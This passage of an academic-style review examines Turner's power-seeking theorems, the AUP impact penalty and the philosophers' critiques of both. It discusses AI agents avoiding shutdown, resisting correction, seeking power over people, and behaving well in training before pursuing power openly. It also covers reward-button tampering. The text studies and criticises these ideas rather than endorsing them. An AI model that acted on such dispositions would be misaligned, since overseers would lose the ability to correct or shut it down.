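Whenever the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent survive. There are two such swaps, so at least twice as many settings favour survival as death. The earlier fork has three swaps, which gives the ratio of three to one.

The agent doesn't have to maximise anything. Suppose its setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and it runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, and it survives for five of the six settings. An agent that chooses one of the three endings at random also counts, since it is more likely to survive than die whatever its utilities. An agent that always runs into the ghost doesn't count, because no setting changes what it does. The random agent "seeks power" in this sense even though it has no motive to survive, because two of the three endings happen to require survival.

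Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms. Suppose an agent is rewarded at the end of an episode for the items it holds, with a fixed value for each kind of item. DQN can't learn to leave the first room however these values are rearranged, so it isn't retargetable in this respect.

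A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. According to their semi-formal argument, if this algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room with the key, the designers must have given keys a higher value than swords. If the designers swap the two values, the algorithm will train an agent to leave and get the sword. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, is probably even more retargetable because it can discover many more combinations of items.

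They give a stronger result for an idealised agent that maximises the reward for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, because it can then see other rooms, hold other items and have other scores. The *n* in the theorem is the number of these screens divided by the number it can reach by staying, rounded down.

Retargetability is a property of the training process, whereas it is the resulting agent that seeks POWER. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, since people want algorithms they can use for many tasks. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, they reason about which agents training would produce rather than testing trained agents, and the implications for real systems are a separate question.

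### From POWER back to the penalty

In an appendix to his dissertation, Turner used this theory to study the AUP penalty. He defined an attainable utility distance between the results of acting and doing nothing:

$$d_{\mathcal D}(a,\varnothing)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[V^*_R(s_a)\big]-\mathbb E\big[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\big]\Big|$$

Here *V*\*ᵣ is the attainable utility for goal *R*, *s*ₐ is the state after the action and *s*_∅ is the state after doing nothing. The formula takes the absolute difference in attainable utility between these states for each goal, then averages over all goals in 𝒟. The general penalty in the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues averages over a finite set of auxiliary goals. If designers draw those goals from 𝒟, the penalty is an estimate of λγ times this distance.

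The distance is at least as large as the change in average attainable utility, because gains and losses can cancel in an average but not in a sum of absolute differences. If every state has the same expected reward, the change in average attainable utility is γ/(1 − γ) times the change in POWER. A large change in POWER compared with inaction therefore always produces a large penalty, apart from sampling error.

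For example, suppose doing nothing leaves the agent in the room with three exits, while acting takes it to a room from which it can reach only one of the same three terminal states. Acting lowers its POWER by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1/2. At γ = 0.996, the distance is therefore at least 249 × 1/4, or about 62. The actual distance is close to this minimum because, apart from any small difference in the rewards of the two rooms, losing options makes no goal easier to achieve.

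The distance can also be large when POWER doesn't change. Suppose acting leads to one terminal state and doing nothing leads to another. POWER is 1/2 either way, but acting leaves the agent better off on some goals and worse off on others. The average difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the distance is about 83. AUP therefore penalises an agent for changing which goals it can achieve, even if its overall ability stays the same.

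The size of the penalty is also limited. When two states can each reach the other in one step, the distance between them stays below 1, whereas distances can in principle approach 250 at γ = 0.996. This reachability limit underlies AUP's advantage over Naive in SafeLife. POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.004, between two states that can reach each other in one step.

Turner proves a more general limit that also covers some moves the agent can't undo. For each policy, he compares the discounted time the agent would spend in each state after acting with the time it would spend there after doing nothing. The distance is at most the largest total difference for any policy. If two one-way corridors lead into the same hall, an agent can't return from one corridor to the other, but it will soon be in the hall either way, so the distance between the corridors is at most 1. He also shows that,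 for very patient agents, the penalty increases as the agent loses more final options. If breaking two machines leaves an agent with only some of the final options it would have after breaking one, the penalty for breaking both is larger.

### How many goals the designer needs

Designers can't measure an agent's ability at every possible goal, so they have to rely on a sample. Turner uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If the distance is multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1, then for *n* independently drawn goals

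$$\Pr(\text{error}\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 185 goals, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error is below 0.1. With the 30 goals used in the five rooms, the corresponding limit is about 0.25, and a single goal gives no useful guarantee. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so a larger world doesn't by itself require more goals. On AXRP, Turner had mentioned the natural worry that it would.

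An error of 0.1 is still large, since at γ = 0.996 it corresponds to 25 on the original scale, compared with less than 1 for a reversible step. The error won't give reversible steps a large penalty, because the reachability limit applies to each goal separately and so to any sample of goals. But it might make the penalty for a moderately damaging action much too small.

The guarantee also covers just one action in one state, and an agent that compares many actions is more likely to find one whose penalty is too low. But the number of goals needed grows slowly as more actions and states are covered. About 880 goals would keep the error below 0.1 for a million combinations of state and action at once, again with 95 per cent probability.

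These calculations assume that the designers know the exact Q-values and draw the goals independently. In SafeLife, the agent had only learned estimates of the Q-values for a single goal, which came from an encoder. Hoeffding's inequality therefore doesn't explain why one goal worked so well there. Turner and his colleagues had conjectured that AUP protected the green patterns because destroying them reduced POWER, but none of these theorems proves this.

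### How much of the question this answers

The theorems explain why an agent's abilities to pursue different goals often decrease together. If an action only removes options, no goal becomes easier to achieve, and every goal that depended on one of those options becomes harder. The theorems also explain why AUP lets agents move around freely while penalising them for large losses of ability.

They don't show that AUP protects the particular goal people care about. If the rescaled distance for an action is 0.01, then at most a tenth of goals can have changed by 0.1 or more, but the goal people care about could be among them. Suppose an agent can bring about 1,000 different final outcomes and people want just one of them. An action that rules out only that outcome would be a disaster for them, yet it would reduce the agent's POWER by only about a millionth.

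The result also depends on how the random goals are defined. On AXRP, Turner described goals that depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In a world without chance, if every such goal is equally likely, equally many goals favour each action, and instrumental convergence disappears. Even dying wouldn't reduce the agent's average ability, as long as the useless actions it tried afterwards could still count towards its goals. A penalty based on these goals would on average be the same for harmless and disastrous actions. Turner said that strong instrumental convergence returns if the goals depend only on observations. He had originally defined attainable utility for histories of actions and observations, so the random goals in AUP need more structure than that definition provides.

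Turner proves one guarantee that covers every goal, but it relies on people correcting the agent and doesn't involve AUP's penalty. He measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst results possible for a goal. If the correct goal could be either of two exact opposites and the agent can't find out which, no policy can guarantee a regret below one half. But if people correct the agent after *t* steps, and it can always get back to its starting state within *k* steps, its regret is at most 1 − γ^(*t*+*k*) for any goal. At γ = 0.996, this limit is about 8 per cent if *t* + *k* is 20 and 33 per cent if it is 100.

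This comes closest to what Turner wanted to explain, since it connects keeping options open with doing well at an unknown goal. But it assumes that people can replace the agent's policy with any other, which Turner calls optimistic, and that the agent doesn't avoid correction. It also doesn't help if the agent must make an irreversible choice at the start. None of the theorems provides a way to set λ or a limit on how often an AUP agent will cause unacceptable damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* identifies both gaps in the original method.

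POWER also measures what the agent can do, while the original question was about people. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to take it from others. On AXRP, Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' scores always add up to the same total. They found that the players' combined power is at least that total, and equals it only when nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. For instance, two bad chess players both have the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing well enough, and their combined power falls as they improve.

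Filan objected that people can also gain power together, for example by inventing vaccines or computers. Turner had no formal account of such cases. He expected the real world to be competitive enough that the most straightforward ways for an AI to gain power would involve taking it from people, but he had not proved this.

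## What the power-seeking theorems are now taken to show

Turner's expectation that an AI would gain power at people's expense was part of a broader forecast in his 2022 dissertation. In the abstract, he wrote that since most goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". In the introduction, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. In the chapter based on his work with Tadepalli, he wrote that with sufficiently advanced training algorithms, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world". He added that training agents to maximise real-world reward was harmless in 2022 only because they couldn't yet learn anything as complicated as thwarting their designers.

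The joint papers were more cautious in places. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. In their abstract, Turner and Tadepalli wrote only that retargetable training procedures "may" eventually produce agents that seek power over people. The dissertation also includes the caveats that the results don't prove anyone will build such agents, and that they give no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests or if changing its parameters can't redirect it to different final outcomes.

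By October 2024, Turner felt conflicted about the papers. He was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis and thought he had found elegant ways to formalise meaningful concepts. But the papers treated reward as the agent's goal, a confusion he considered typical of online AI safety discussions around 2018. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* so that it would stop potentially misleading people into using optimal policies to predict what reinforcement learning will produce.

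This regret is about the forecast, which can be wrong even if the definition of POWER and the proofs are sound. AI systems might still seek power even if the theorems give us no reason to expect it.

### From most reward functions to a trained agent

Suppose a cleaning robot can end the day in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off in its dock. Its reward depends only on its final state. By the theorems' method of counting, nine tenths of the ways of assigning ten different rewards to these states favour staying on. Predicting a real robot's behaviour from this count requires several more steps.

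Predicting what robots will do requires turning the count into a probability. The count gives every assignment of rewards the same weight, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. They might give the highest reward to being switched off in the dock by evening, in which case every robot they build would have a reward function from the remaining tenth. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calls this the problem of designer neutrality in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and argues that results which assume nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

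The rewards people choose may also favour staying on. A robot that earns reward for fetching coffee can't fetch any while it is switched off. But this conclusion comes from the chosen reward alone, and it would be just as strong if most other reward functions favoured shutdown.

A trained policy may differ from the optimal policy for its reward function. An optimal robot compares all ten final states and heads for the best one, but a trained robot might have learned a routine that worked in the rooms where it practised, without ever comparing them. In his dissertation, Turner suggested a way to close part of this gap. Some algorithms get closer to an optimal policy the longer they run, such as value iteration, which repeatedly improves its estimates of how much each state is worth. He conjectured that after a long but finite time, such an algorithm would show the same tendencies as an optimal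 policy, because the effects of its random starting point would fade. The conjecture doesn't cover training a large neural network, which isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal policy.

The retargetability argument doesn't require optimal behaviour, but it still requires that swapping the rewards of two outcomes redirects the trained agent from one to the other. The dissertation makes this condition explicit by limiting the prediction to learned policies "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. By July 2022, two months after the dissertation's date, Turner no longer assumed that they would.

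He returned to the subject in a 2024 essay about arguments for AI risk that he considered wrong, but warned readers not to take it as a case for optimism about future systems. In the discussion that followed, another researcher distinguished a policy that is *optimised for* something from one that is *optimal for* it, since training can increase a policy's reward without bringing it close to the highest possible reward. The same researcher said people had studied optimal agents because they are easier to analyse and might resemble powerful future systems more closely than current systems do. Another participant pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches through possible moves and gets closer to optimal play the longer it searches. Optimal policies may therefore be a reasonable guide to systems that do a lot of explicit planning, but the theorems don't show this,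 and it would have to be shown for each kind of system.

It also takes a further step to get from agents avoiding shutdown to agents taking over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help many agents achieve their goals, the claim that many agents will pursue it, and the stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In their first paper, Turner and his co-authors conjectured that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone else, but Thorstad points out that they gave no extended argument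 for this.

### Whether the work was worth doing

In his 2022 retrospective on his PhD, Turner wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Krakovna asked him why. She agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from deconfusion, and had moved on from them herself. But a better understanding of power-seeking seemed pretty useful to her.

Turner asked her to imagine someone looking back after the alignment problem had been solved and saying that it might not have been solved without his work clarifying power-seeking. He didn't find that plausible. He granted that it is easy to belittle research by reframing it this way, but thought the reframing was fair in this case.

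This test is demanding, but reasonable given that Turner thought at the time that unaligned AI would probably wipe out humanity. Someone who believes that has much to lose by spending years on work that is merely better than nothing, because those years could have gone into something decisive.

Krakovna did find the imagined story plausible. She thought researchers might build on Turner's formalisation to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within a safe set of options. This use depends much more on the definition of power than on the forecast that systems will seek it. If designers could measure how much power an action would give a system, they could restrict such actions without knowing how likely the system was to take them. The difficulties with AUP show that it is hard to turn such a measurement into a reliable restraint, but not that the measurement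 is useless. Turner's test also requires one line of work to be indispensable, whereas most research contributes only in combination with other work.

She also argued that the power-seeking paper was useful for persuasion. She had often referred DeepMind researchers to it, especially those working on reinforcement learning, and considered a formal conference paper a much better reference for them than *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro's informal 2008 paper on the same idea. She hoped that convincing such people that alignment is hard would help the field coordinate on not building artificial general intelligence.

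Turner's later regret is relevant to this second argument. Reinforcement learning researchers know what an optimal policy is, so the paper uses terms they understand, but they may also be the readers most inclined to apply it to the agents they train. Krakovna wanted the paper to get them to take the question seriously. But if they conclude that a theorem predicts how their systems will behave, they have accepted the forecast for a bad reason, even if the forecast is right.

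The definition has had uses that don't depend on this. Turner reports in his dissertation that he supervised junior researchers who extended it to environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and who proved that power-seeking tendencies exist in a toy example.

### Adding training to the proof

Krakovna herself went on to study the gap between reward functions and trained agents with her DeepMind colleague János Kramár. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they accept that training doesn't pick goals at random and that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. They assume instead that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal.

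They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's experience equally well. In an earlier experiment, other researchers moved the coin elsewhere after training, and the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

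Krakovna and Kramár then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training doesn't constrain their rewards. Swapping those rewards in a goal that is compatible with training therefore produces another compatible goal.

Suppose shutting down is optimal for the agent's goal, even though the agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once and can visit some other states repeatedly. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any of those other states. Swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit lets the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer optimal. With *n* such states, there are *n* different swaps, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. For nine states, that is 90 per cent.

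A state counts towards *n* only if repeated visits are worth more than one immediate visit after discounting. At γ = 0.996, a state where the agent can stay forever can take more than 1,300 steps to reach and still count. At γ = 0.5, it counts only if the agent can reach it in one step. The result is therefore strongest for agents that care a lot about the distant future.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The most important assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set. This brings back the equal weighting of reward functions, but only for states the agent never saw in training, and its behaviour in those states determines whether it shuts down. The CoinRun results suggest that learned behaviour doesn't become random in new situations. The agents carried over a regularity from training, although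 the wrong one, and kept running to the end of the new levels. They would have had no reason to do so if their goals had assigned arbitrary rewards to those levels.

The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. An agent that loses a point for every step it stays active, and nothing for being off, would rather shut down. Adding the same amount to every reward makes a difference here because shutting down ends the stream of rewards, though it should make none in a theory where only the order of preferences matters.

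The paper shows that fitting the training data perfectly isn't enough to rule out resistance to shutdown. It doesn't establish how likely that resistance is, because the likelihood depends on which of the goals that fit the data real training tends to produce.

### When the number of states decides the answer

The theorems also have technical limits. In an online discussion, one critic pointed out that they often don't apply when the agent can take a reversible action. The version for agents that discount future reward compares two actions, and requires that the agent can't reach the states they lead to after doing anything else. If the agent can take a different action and then undo it, it can still choose either of the two afterwards, so the condition fails. Most realistic environments allow many such reversible actions. The version for agents that maximise average reward is less affected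 by this problem, because it compares only where the agent spends its time in the long run. The critic also thought that the theorems generally don't apply when chance affects what happens, but did not claim that they prove nothing useful.

Thorstad illustrates a more basic objection with a place called Dreamland. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

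Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the forecast with two bad choices. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, their number doesn't matter, but then it also shouldn't matter that shutdown is only one state.

The second reply seems right. An agent that wants paperclips has no more reason to enter a large Dreamland than a small one, since neither contains any paperclips. It does have a good reason to avoid shutdown, because it makes no paperclips while it is off. The informal argument for staying on therefore still holds, but it depends on what the agent wants rather than on the number of states.

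AUP had the same problem with random goals that assign different values to different arrangements of air molecules. In both cases, someone has to choose which differences between states a goal can be about, and that choice can't be derived from the mathematics. The proofs remain correct once the states are fixed, but their relevance to a real machine depends on whether the chosen states match distinctions that its goals are likely to make.

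Thorstad also argues that permuting an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers makes robbery the better choice, but he doubts that he could easily have ended up with those values. If blackmail and murder are added at −150 and −500, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers favour a crime, up from one of the two ways before. Yet he argues that having more crimes available does not make him more likely to become a criminal.

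This is a good objection to treating a count as a probability. It gives less reassurance about AI, because upbringing and human nature explain why most people don't rob old ladies, and a machine has neither. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system with imperfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. He would need evidence about what training does to support that forecast, just as Turner did for the opposite one.

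### Random desires without Markov decision processes

Two other philosophers have asked what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. They use decision theory, so their results don't depend on discounted rewards or the details of reinforcement learning.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are three or more actions and the random desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an action the less it leaves to chance.

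Suppose one action has a certain outcome and two others are gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes. Random desires for a gamble's four outcomes tend to average out, so its expected value usually isn't extreme. The value of the certain outcome varies twice as much as a gamble's expected value, so the certain action is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst. If the actions share no outcomes, Sia chooses the certain action about 40 per cent of the time and each gamble about 30 per cent.

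Gallow finds two further biases, towards preserving current desires and towards having more choices later. The second agrees with the theorems about keeping options open, but he doesn't think it amounts to a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave Sia with fewer agents to interact with.

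Even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also criticises defining power as having more options. More options take longer to consider, and other people may resent someone who has far more choices than they do. This criticism applies less to POWER than to a simple count of options, because POWER measures the value an agent can attain. But POWER assumes that agents choose the best policy without effort, so it leaves out the effort of considering more options. Even when power would be valuable, seeking it can be a mistake. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

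Part of the disagreement with Turner comes from what the random desires can be about. Gallow lets Sia care about which action she takes as well as where it leads. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may not want to stop calculating to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so an agent can't prefer one action to another that leads to the same state unless the model represents the outcomes as different states. Turner had noticed that instrumental convergence disappears if goals can be any function of an agent's whole history. Neither choice is obviously the right way to describe ignorance about a machine's goals.

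Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He calls Turner and colleagues' paper the closest precedent for his own positive arguments, but thinks the existing theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and its environment. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree. Each branch makes available certain lotteries, which are sets of probabilities over final outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of another. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

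He defines "wider" in several ways. In one version, a branch gives more power if it offers every lottery the other branch does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose that branch, whatever distribution the goals are drawn from. In a stronger version, the branch lets the agent improve on the other branch's lotteries in every direction. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose it.

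Such an agent will even take a risk to get there. Suppose one branch gives three outcomes equal chances, while the other also lets the agent shift 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the first branch is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6. It would therefore try for the second branch even if the attempt carried a risk of up to about 17 per cent of leaving it with the worst outcome.

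These versions of power rarely rank real choices, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore tries a looser version, which, like the theorems about POWER, allows relabelling of outcomes. One branch gives more power than another if it contains a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, plus something extra. The results are weaker here, as one of his examples shows:

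| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers the same lottery as going up, but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus one extra lottery. Yet any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and any agent with the opposite preference will go down. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is no more likely to go down than up.

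Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, we can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful unless we also know something about its goals. He thinks the prediction that agents will seek power becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, since an agent that could bring about almost anything would have to give up very little to gain that power. But it also means the prediction is least useful for the ordinary choices that researchers could most easily observe.

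Tarsney says that he aims to partially defend one premise in the argument for catastrophic risk, and that he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument. Even so, his results give some support to the central idea behind the theorems without relying on Turner's definition of POWER or on the assumption that agents maximise discounted reward.

### Other grounds for the forecast

Another argument for expecting AI to seek power is based on what training is likely to reinforce. In the version presented in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a capable system develops far-reaching goals that people don't share. While it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it behaves well and earns high reward. This reinforces its goals, because they led it to behave well. When it recognises that training has ended, it seeks power more openly.

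This argument still requires the premise that power is useful for many goals, but it depends mostly on claims about training. It would fail if training rarely produced such goals, or if good behaviour in training usually came from motives that people would endorse. Researchers can investigate both questions, but counting permutations of a reward function won't answer either.

Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong. As part of his case, he tested a scenario in which a superintelligent AI gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials faster and find a cure for cancer. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider doing this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that known examples of systems learning the wrong goal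 often involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

The conversation is evidence that a language model can recognise a bad way of following an instruction, which counts against the idea that an AI would take every request literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real resources and a strong incentive. Turner had already answered a similar objection in his dissertation, writing that an AI may well know what people want and still not do it.

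The strength of any desire for power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but doesn't obliterate its rivals, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since states have often done terrible things to people whose welfare they gave only a little weight. But it shows why a forecast needs to cover an AI's other motives and their strength, which POWER was never meant to measure.

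## Why Turner turned from penalties to how trained systems acquire values

By 2021, Turner had begun to doubt that a better reward formula would determine an AI's motives at all. On AXRP, he said AUP didn't engage with inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective its designers train it on.

Suppose designers found a penalty that measured impact perfectly and used it to train a cleaning robot in a hundred houses. The robot might learn to avoid damaging anything, or it might only learn to steer around vases. If vases are the only fragile things in those houses, the designers can't tell which it learned. In a new house with a glass sculpture on the floor, a robot that only steers around vases might drive into it. The formula would give that collision a large penalty, but the robot never learned to avoid everything the formula penalizes. The designers can't fix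 this by improving the formula, because it already measures impact perfectly.

Turner also doubted that the agents people want are well described as maximising an objective. He thought people and their goals might not fit that description very well, except in a trivial sense. He pointed out that everyone maximises some objective, such as one that assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other, but such an objective can't be used to predict what anyone will do next.

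Turner didn't yet have an alternative. When Filan asked which questions he had missed, Turner suggested asking for the best case against his own expectation that AI would seek power. He answered that training on many shared tasks might give agents a strong drive to cooperate. Their goals might also stay narrow, so that they reacted to situations in sophisticated ways, a bit like a thermostat, without trying to optimise the whole world. Turner didn't find this very convincing, but five months later he was developing a theory that had much in common with it.

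### The question about neuroscientists

In early 2022, another researcher, Quintin Pope, approached Turner with what he claimed was a new way of thinking about alignment. One of his starting points was the question of why neuroscientists, who know a lot about the brain's reward system, don't wirehead (stimulate their own reward circuitry and give up everything else).

Evolution can't have prepared people for wireheading specifically, because our ancestors had no electrodes. They did have drugs, which are somewhat similar, but it would be surprising if an aversion that evolved in response to drugs carried over so well to something so different. Pope thought it was worth finding out how people form values that hold up in such a new situation, because we want the values of future AI systems to do the same.

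Turner wrote in his 2022 look back at his doctorate that within a few days his gut feeling was that Pope was broadly right. He noticed he had been suppressing this thought because believing that anyone could solve the alignment problem seemed not sceptical enough. He gave the idea about a 5 per cent chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to a solution, which was enough for him to promote it even though he expected to end up looking a little silly.

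Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence in the same retrospective. In that sentence, he also called it cool that the SafeLife agent had become cautious just by preserving its ability to pursue a single goal that nobody had designed by hand.

Turner also explained why he had kept working on impact measures and power-seeking for so long. In the summer of 2019, Filan recommended that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself that it made more sense to read more papers. By 2022, he thought he had stuck to problems with well-defined boundaries because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not they were useful for alignment.

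### How much weight the verdict can bear

Turner's new ideas made him more optimistic about alignment but more pessimistic about older approaches. Among these he listed AUP and three other proposals for training or supervising advanced AI (iterated distillation and amplification, eliciting latent knowledge, and recursive reward modelling). But he admitted his new understanding "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He suspected that he hadn't wanted to face how confused he was, and had clung to the hope that they could work. Once he had another reason for hope, it felt safe to admit that he didn't expect much from them.

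This admission makes the verdict weak evidence on its own. Other people can check a specific objection, such as a new case in which the penalty fails, much more easily than a change in how someone feels about four quite different proposals at once.

If Turner's suspicion is right, he was already pessimistic before his 2022 verdict and only became willing to say so that year. Some of his earlier optimism would also deserve less weight. For example, his 2020 estimate of 85 per cent for AUP's informal aim may partly reflect the hopefulness he later described. But he wasn't sure of this explanation, and the older methods may simply have looked dull next to an exciting new one.

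Turner had also decided to stop writing defensively. He recalled worrying about upvotes and criticism, and he now thought these worries had kept him from saying what he believed. A year earlier, he might have qualified a word like "pointless". Its bluntness suggests that he was giving his honest opinion, but it doesn't make the opinion better supported.

There are better reasons for the verdict outside the retrospective. By 2020, Turner and his critics had found specific ways the penalty could measure the wrong thing, and in 2021 he raised concerns about inner alignment. In July 2022, he published an essay on what reward does during training, which turned those concerns into an argument that readers can check against the mathematics.

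### One update

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which train a network by directly adjusting how likely it is to take each action. In their simplest form, the agent tries something, receives a total reward *R*, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here π_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and α is the learning rate, which sets the general size of the changes. The gradient ∇ is the direction to change the parameters to make the action the agent just took more likely.

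Suppose the agent in the crate room can push the crate, step aside or wait. The policy has a score for each action, and a higher score makes the action more likely. At first all three scores are 0, so each action has a probability of one third. With α = 1, the algorithm raises the score of the chosen action by *R* times 2/3 and lowers each of the other two by *R* times 1/3.

If the agent steps aside and receives a total reward of 0.9, its score for stepping aside goes up by 0.6 and the other two scores each go down by 0.3. The table uses invented rewards to show the probabilities after this update and after three alternatives.

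| What the agent tried | Total reward | Push | Step aside | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step aside | 0.9 | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| Step aside | 0.3 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Push, without a penalty | 0.9 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Push, with a penalty of 1.2 | −0.3 | 27% | 36% | 36% |

The reward controls how far the probabilities move and in which direction. A reward of 0.3 changes the scores a third as much as a reward of 0.9, and a reward of 0 doesn't change them at all. Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate that varies from one piece of data to the next. He makes the same comparison in the warnings he later added to his old AUP posts, where he tells readers not to think of reward as an incentive.

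PPO, the algorithm that trained the SafeLife agents, is more complicated. It compares the result of an action with an estimate of the expected result, so a small positive reward can make an action less likely if the agent usually does better. The reward still affects the policy by changing how likely actions are.

The update doesn't depend on why the agent stepped aside. One agent might be trying to reach the goal square, another trying to get reward, and a third just following the wall. If all three start with the same probabilities and step aside, the update reinforces stepping aside in each of them. It acts on whatever computations produced the action, and Turner argued that these will usually be about the task. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training will strengthen those parts of its decision-making.

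In the first version of the essay, Turner described this as reinforcing computations that already exist. He corrected the description in November 2022 because training can also build new ones.

### What Turner meant by pursuing reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Suppose the rubbish robot's trainers give it reward by pressing a button, and the robot learns how the button works. A reward optimizer would try to press the button itself. A robot that only wants the rubbish in the bin would see that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that it would then pick up less rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

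People who fear that robots will try to press their reward button often point out that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about doing so. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

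Some algorithms are guaranteed to find an optimal policy for their reward function, but only under conditions that Turner thought irrelevant to real systems. Value iteration, for example, would discover that taking cocaine on the other side of the world was highly rewarding and produce a policy of travelling there to take it. A real agent can avoid the drug by never trying it. An agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so nobody would design a general-purpose agent to explore that way.

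None of this makes the robot safe. Pope remarked that it might still want to control the button, because whoever holds it can change the robot's values. The robot would then be seeking power, but not reward.

### What follows for the penalty

A penalised reward can shape what an agent learns without becoming the agent's goal. The SafeLife agent learned to leave most green patterns alone, but its score doesn't show whether it learned something general about keeping its options open or just a way of moving around green cells.

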